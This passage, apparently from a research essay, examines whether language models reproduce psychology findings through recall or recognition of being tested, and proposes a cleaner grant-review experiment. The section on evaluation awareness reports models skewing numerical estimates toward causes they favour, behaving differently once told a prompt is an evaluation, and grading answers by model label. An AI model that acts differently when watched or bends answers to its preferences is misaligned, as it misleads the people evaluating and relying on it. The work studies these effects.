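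Across all 30 scenarios, the rewording shifted people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The correlation between people's ratings and the model's fell from 0.99 to 0.53. Llama 3.1 70B shifted by 1.18 points. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B tuned on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments, shifted by 1.25, so the extra training made little difference.

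These results could come from memory of the published scenarios or from a general tendency to read a phrase as a more common one that resembles it. Telling the two apart would require unpublished scenarios with equally small changes. All the models tested are well behind current ones, which may read such sentences more carefully.

Bose's experiments are closer to what is needed for the Rokia studies, because they vary the story separately from whether the prompt names the experiment. Some prompts named the experiment, and others presented it as a routine task. Both kinds came in two versions, one with the textbook story and one with an invented story that had the same structure.

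In the conformity experiment, the model answered an easy question, such as which of several lines matched another, after five scripted participants had all given the same wrong answer. In the framing experiment, the model chose between a certain outcome and a gamble, both described in terms of either gains or losses. The sunk cost experiment tested whether the model was more likely to continue a project if money had already been spent on it. The table shows the results for GPT-OSS-120B without a persona. It gives the share of answers that followed the group for conformity, and the difference between versions in percentage points for the other two effects.

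| Effect | People | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 37% | 0% | 83% | 0% | 39% |
| Framing | 50 | 2 | 62 | 2 | 79 |
| Sunk cost | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Naming the experiment created the first two effects. In the conformity experiment, the model sometimes wrote the correct answer and then changed it to match the group. The framing effect was larger with an invented story, so memory of a particular textbook result can't fully explain it, though that comparison used only one story of each kind. The model may know the general pattern and apply it to new content. It may also treat the name as an instruction, because "conformity experiment" strongly implies that the participant should conform.

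Two Llama models almost never conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. The larger one conformed more often when Bose added a sentence describing it as warm, cooperative and attached to group harmony. It then followed the group in 46% of answers to the named textbook version but only 4% with invented material. This looks like recall of the textbook case, but the Llama models also made more mistakes on the invented task when they answered alone, so the two versions differed in difficulty.

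GPT-OSS-120B, which Raiyan also tested, had one of the strongest preferences for a named child. Some of that preference could depend on the announcement of a behavioural economics study. Somebody could check this with the public data from Raiyan's first experiment, which included prompts without a persona.

Changing only the wording of a story seems to matter much less. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, rewrote the materials of two human studies and gave the new versions to four models. One version paraphrased the text, and another replaced names of people and places with general descriptions. The score in the table estimates the probability that the models' answers and the human data support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists.

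| Study | Original | Paraphrased | Names removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether people call harmful side effects intentional more often than helpful ones | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Trust game, in which players decide how much money to send and return | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Memory of exact wording therefore explains little of the models' performance here. But both rewrites kept the quantities, the answer options and the structure, so a model could still recognise an experiment from those. A model could also still recognise the experiments in Raiyan's paraphrases.

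Another test of simple recall is whether a model reproduces all of a study's results or only some. The models Liu tested favoured victims when rating character, as people do, but did not rate a victim lower for having consented to something beforehand, as people also do. A model copying the literature should have shown both effects. But training that discourages blaming victims could have hidden the second, so its absence doesn't rule out recall of the first.

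### When a model notices that it is being tested

A model may recognise a test even when all the materials are new. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it can change the model's moral choices. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models for numerical estimates, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user also mentioned a bet with a friend, in which an estimate above a threshold would send a donation to a good cause and one below it to a bad cause. Other prompts reversed the two causes.

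The threshold was each model's usual estimate, so if the bet had no effect, answers would land on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed there in about 90% of answers, and GPT-5.6 in 58%. Betley and colleagues then repeated the experiment on some of the models with an opening sentence that called the prompt "part of a model evaluation" designed to test behaviour. The bias fell greatly and nearly disappeared in Claude Opus 4.7, while Gemini 3.1 Pro landed on the bad side more than half the time.

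Betley and colleagues infer that the models were not already treating the original prompt as a test, because if they had been, the sentence would have made no difference. This inference is reasonable, though the sentence may also have worked as a warning to be careful. Either way, the result shows that an announcement can change how much a moral consideration affects an answer. Raiyan's experiments use a persona that makes a similar announcement, so they can't show how the models would treat the same appeals in ordinary use.

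What models write about being tested is a poor guide to how much it affects them. In the giraffe experiment, 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning texts explicitly mentioned a test or an artificial scenario, as did 2.6% of the summaries that users see. Kimi and Qwen models mentioned these much more often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which shifting a model's internal sense of being tested changed its behaviour, in different directions for different models. But Knecht and colleagues, whom *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also cites, found that reasoning models' answers changed little when the models said they were being tested.

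Asking many questions in one conversation makes a test easier to notice. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), models played characters who answered a series of advice questions in a single chat. One character called the series a "lightning round" and later guessed that its purpose was to see whether the character's advice changed between scenarios. Researchers can avoid this by starting a new conversation for each question. When they compare separate and joint evaluation in a shared chat, some of the difference between the two modes may come from the model inferring what the experimenter is varying.

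### Checks for recognition and what they miss

Using new names and settings is the easiest precaution, but Bose's framing result shows that a model may still apply a familiar pattern to an invented story. New names also carry their own associations, so an experiment should use many names and assign them at random.

Researchers can also leave out labels that would identify a study, as Alexander and Kling did by withholding the published name of their water-quality scale. They acknowledge that this reduces the risk of recall but doesn't remove it, because a model's training data may include enough economics for it to infer the expected result of a scope test.

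Liu and colleagues gave models a study's materials and then asked whether they knew the study. DeepSeek V3.2 identified the source of the side-effect study every time and GPT-OSS-120B only 5% of the time, yet both reproduced the human result almost perfectly. DeepSeek recognised the trust game in 95% of runs and GPT-OSS in 65%, but neither behaved like people in it.

Liu and colleagues conclude that recognising a study is neither necessary nor sufficient for reproducing its result. This is good evidence that models don't simply copy the studies they can name, but weaker evidence against contamination, since a model may have learned a pattern of answers without being able to name its source. A model that recognises the trust game may also have read what a purely self-interested player should do, and follow that instead of the human data. Its answers would then be scored as a failure to reproduce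 human behaviour, even though recognition had caused them.

A quiz can test whether a model has memorised a text by asking it to pick the original passage from among altered versions. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) used such a quiz on 200 published descriptions of places. With probabilities averaged over the order of the options, GPT-6 Luna gave the original the highest probability for 47.2% of the descriptions, compared with 25% by chance. The figure was also 47.2% for 200 new, unpublished descriptions, so the model probably chose the originals because they read more smoothly, rather than because it had memorised them. A quiz about Rokia's appeal would need the same control, with newly written appeals. It would still test only memory of the wording, and a model may have learned the result of the experiment without memorising the appeal.

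Human studies published after a model's training ended offer another check, because their results can't have been in its training data. The researcher has to know when training ended, switch off web search, and make sure no draft or conference talk appeared earlier. A new study of an old effect is a weaker check, since the model may predict the new result from the old ones. It would be informative mainly if people's answers differed from what the older studies suggest.

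Hiding the comparison inside ordinary work is the most promising approach, but it is rare. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveyed 69 papers that test models' moral competence. Of these, 66 used fixed sets of cases, which later models may have seen in training. Almost all pointed out the morally relevant facts in advance, and only one made models find those facts in raw information.

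Betley and colleagues hid a comparison in a grading task. They gave coding agents a spreadsheet of answers, all written by one model but labelled with the names of several, and asked the agents to grade them. The agents gave higher grades to answers labelled as coming from more capable models. In another exploratory test, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

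An experiment could hide a named child in a spreadsheet of aid applications in the same way, but the disguise must be plausible. In the giraffe experiment, most models recognised the bet as an attempt to manipulate them, even when they didn't call it a test.

### A design for a cleaner test

Suppose a model is an assistant at a relief agency and reviews one grant application per conversation. A clinic has chosen patients who will die without an operation and will almost certainly recover with it. The agency must pay the total price listed in the application in full or not at all, and any money it doesn't spend goes to its other programmes. The model checks the arithmetic, lists missing documents, and approves or declines the grant. The prompt doesn't mention a study or give the model the role of a participant.

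Each application is for one patient or eight. Every version gives the patients' ages and illness. The identified versions add each patient's name and a sentence about their life, and the unidentified ones add a passage of the same length about the clinic. The price varies across conversations, with ten amounts from $1,000 to $10 million. The model's valuation of a rescue is the price at which it approves half the applications. Half the forms should ask whether to approve the grant and half whether to decline it, so that a habit of answering "yes" cancels out.

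These are invented results for one model.

| | One patient | Eight patients |
|---|---|---|
| Unidentified | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| Identified | $60,000 | $200,000 |

Identification raises the value of saving one patient by half and adds nothing for eight, which is the singularity effect. Because values for eight patients should be larger, it makes sense to compare proportions instead of dollars:

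ln(60,000 / 40,000) − ln(200,000 / 200,000) = 0.41.

A result of zero would mean that names and stories raised both values by the same proportion. Sensitivity to number is the exponent of a power curve through the two values in a row:

ln(200,000 / 40,000) / ln(8) = 0.77 for unidentified patients, and
ln(200,000 / 60,000) / ln(8) = 0.58 for identified ones.

Both exponents lie between 0 (a flat response) and 1 (a proportional response). A negative exponent would violate dominance, because the total price is the same for one patient as for eight.

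To measure recognition, a third of the prompts would have no label, as described. Another third would label the task as part of a study of the identifiable victim effect. The rest would name an unrelated effect, such as anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate). Bose proposes such wrong labels but has not yet tested them. If names and stories affect the answers only under the correct label, the model's knowledge of the effect is producing the result. If both labels change the answers equally, the model is probably responding to the mention of a study. A preference equally strong in all three conditions would be much better evidence of how the model treats applicants in ordinary work.

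The two levels of identity, two group sizes, three labels and ten prices make 120 versions. With 20 applications that differ in country, illness and patients' names, each model would answer 2,400 prompts once. The analysis should treat the 20 applications, not the 2,400 answers, as the independent units. All versions should run in mixed order over the same days, since GPT-4o's trolley answers changed within nine days. Himmelreich also recommends recording the code OpenAI returns with each answer, which identifies the software set-up that produced it.

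People should review the same applications as the models, and the researchers should keep both the materials and the human results private until the models have finished. That would give a human comparison that no model could have read.

A model that reviews one application at a time may still find an application for eight patients hard to judge without a reference point. A second round could put the one-patient and eight-patient applications in the same file, among 30 unrelated requests for vehicles, vaccines and repairs, and ask the model to rank them all.
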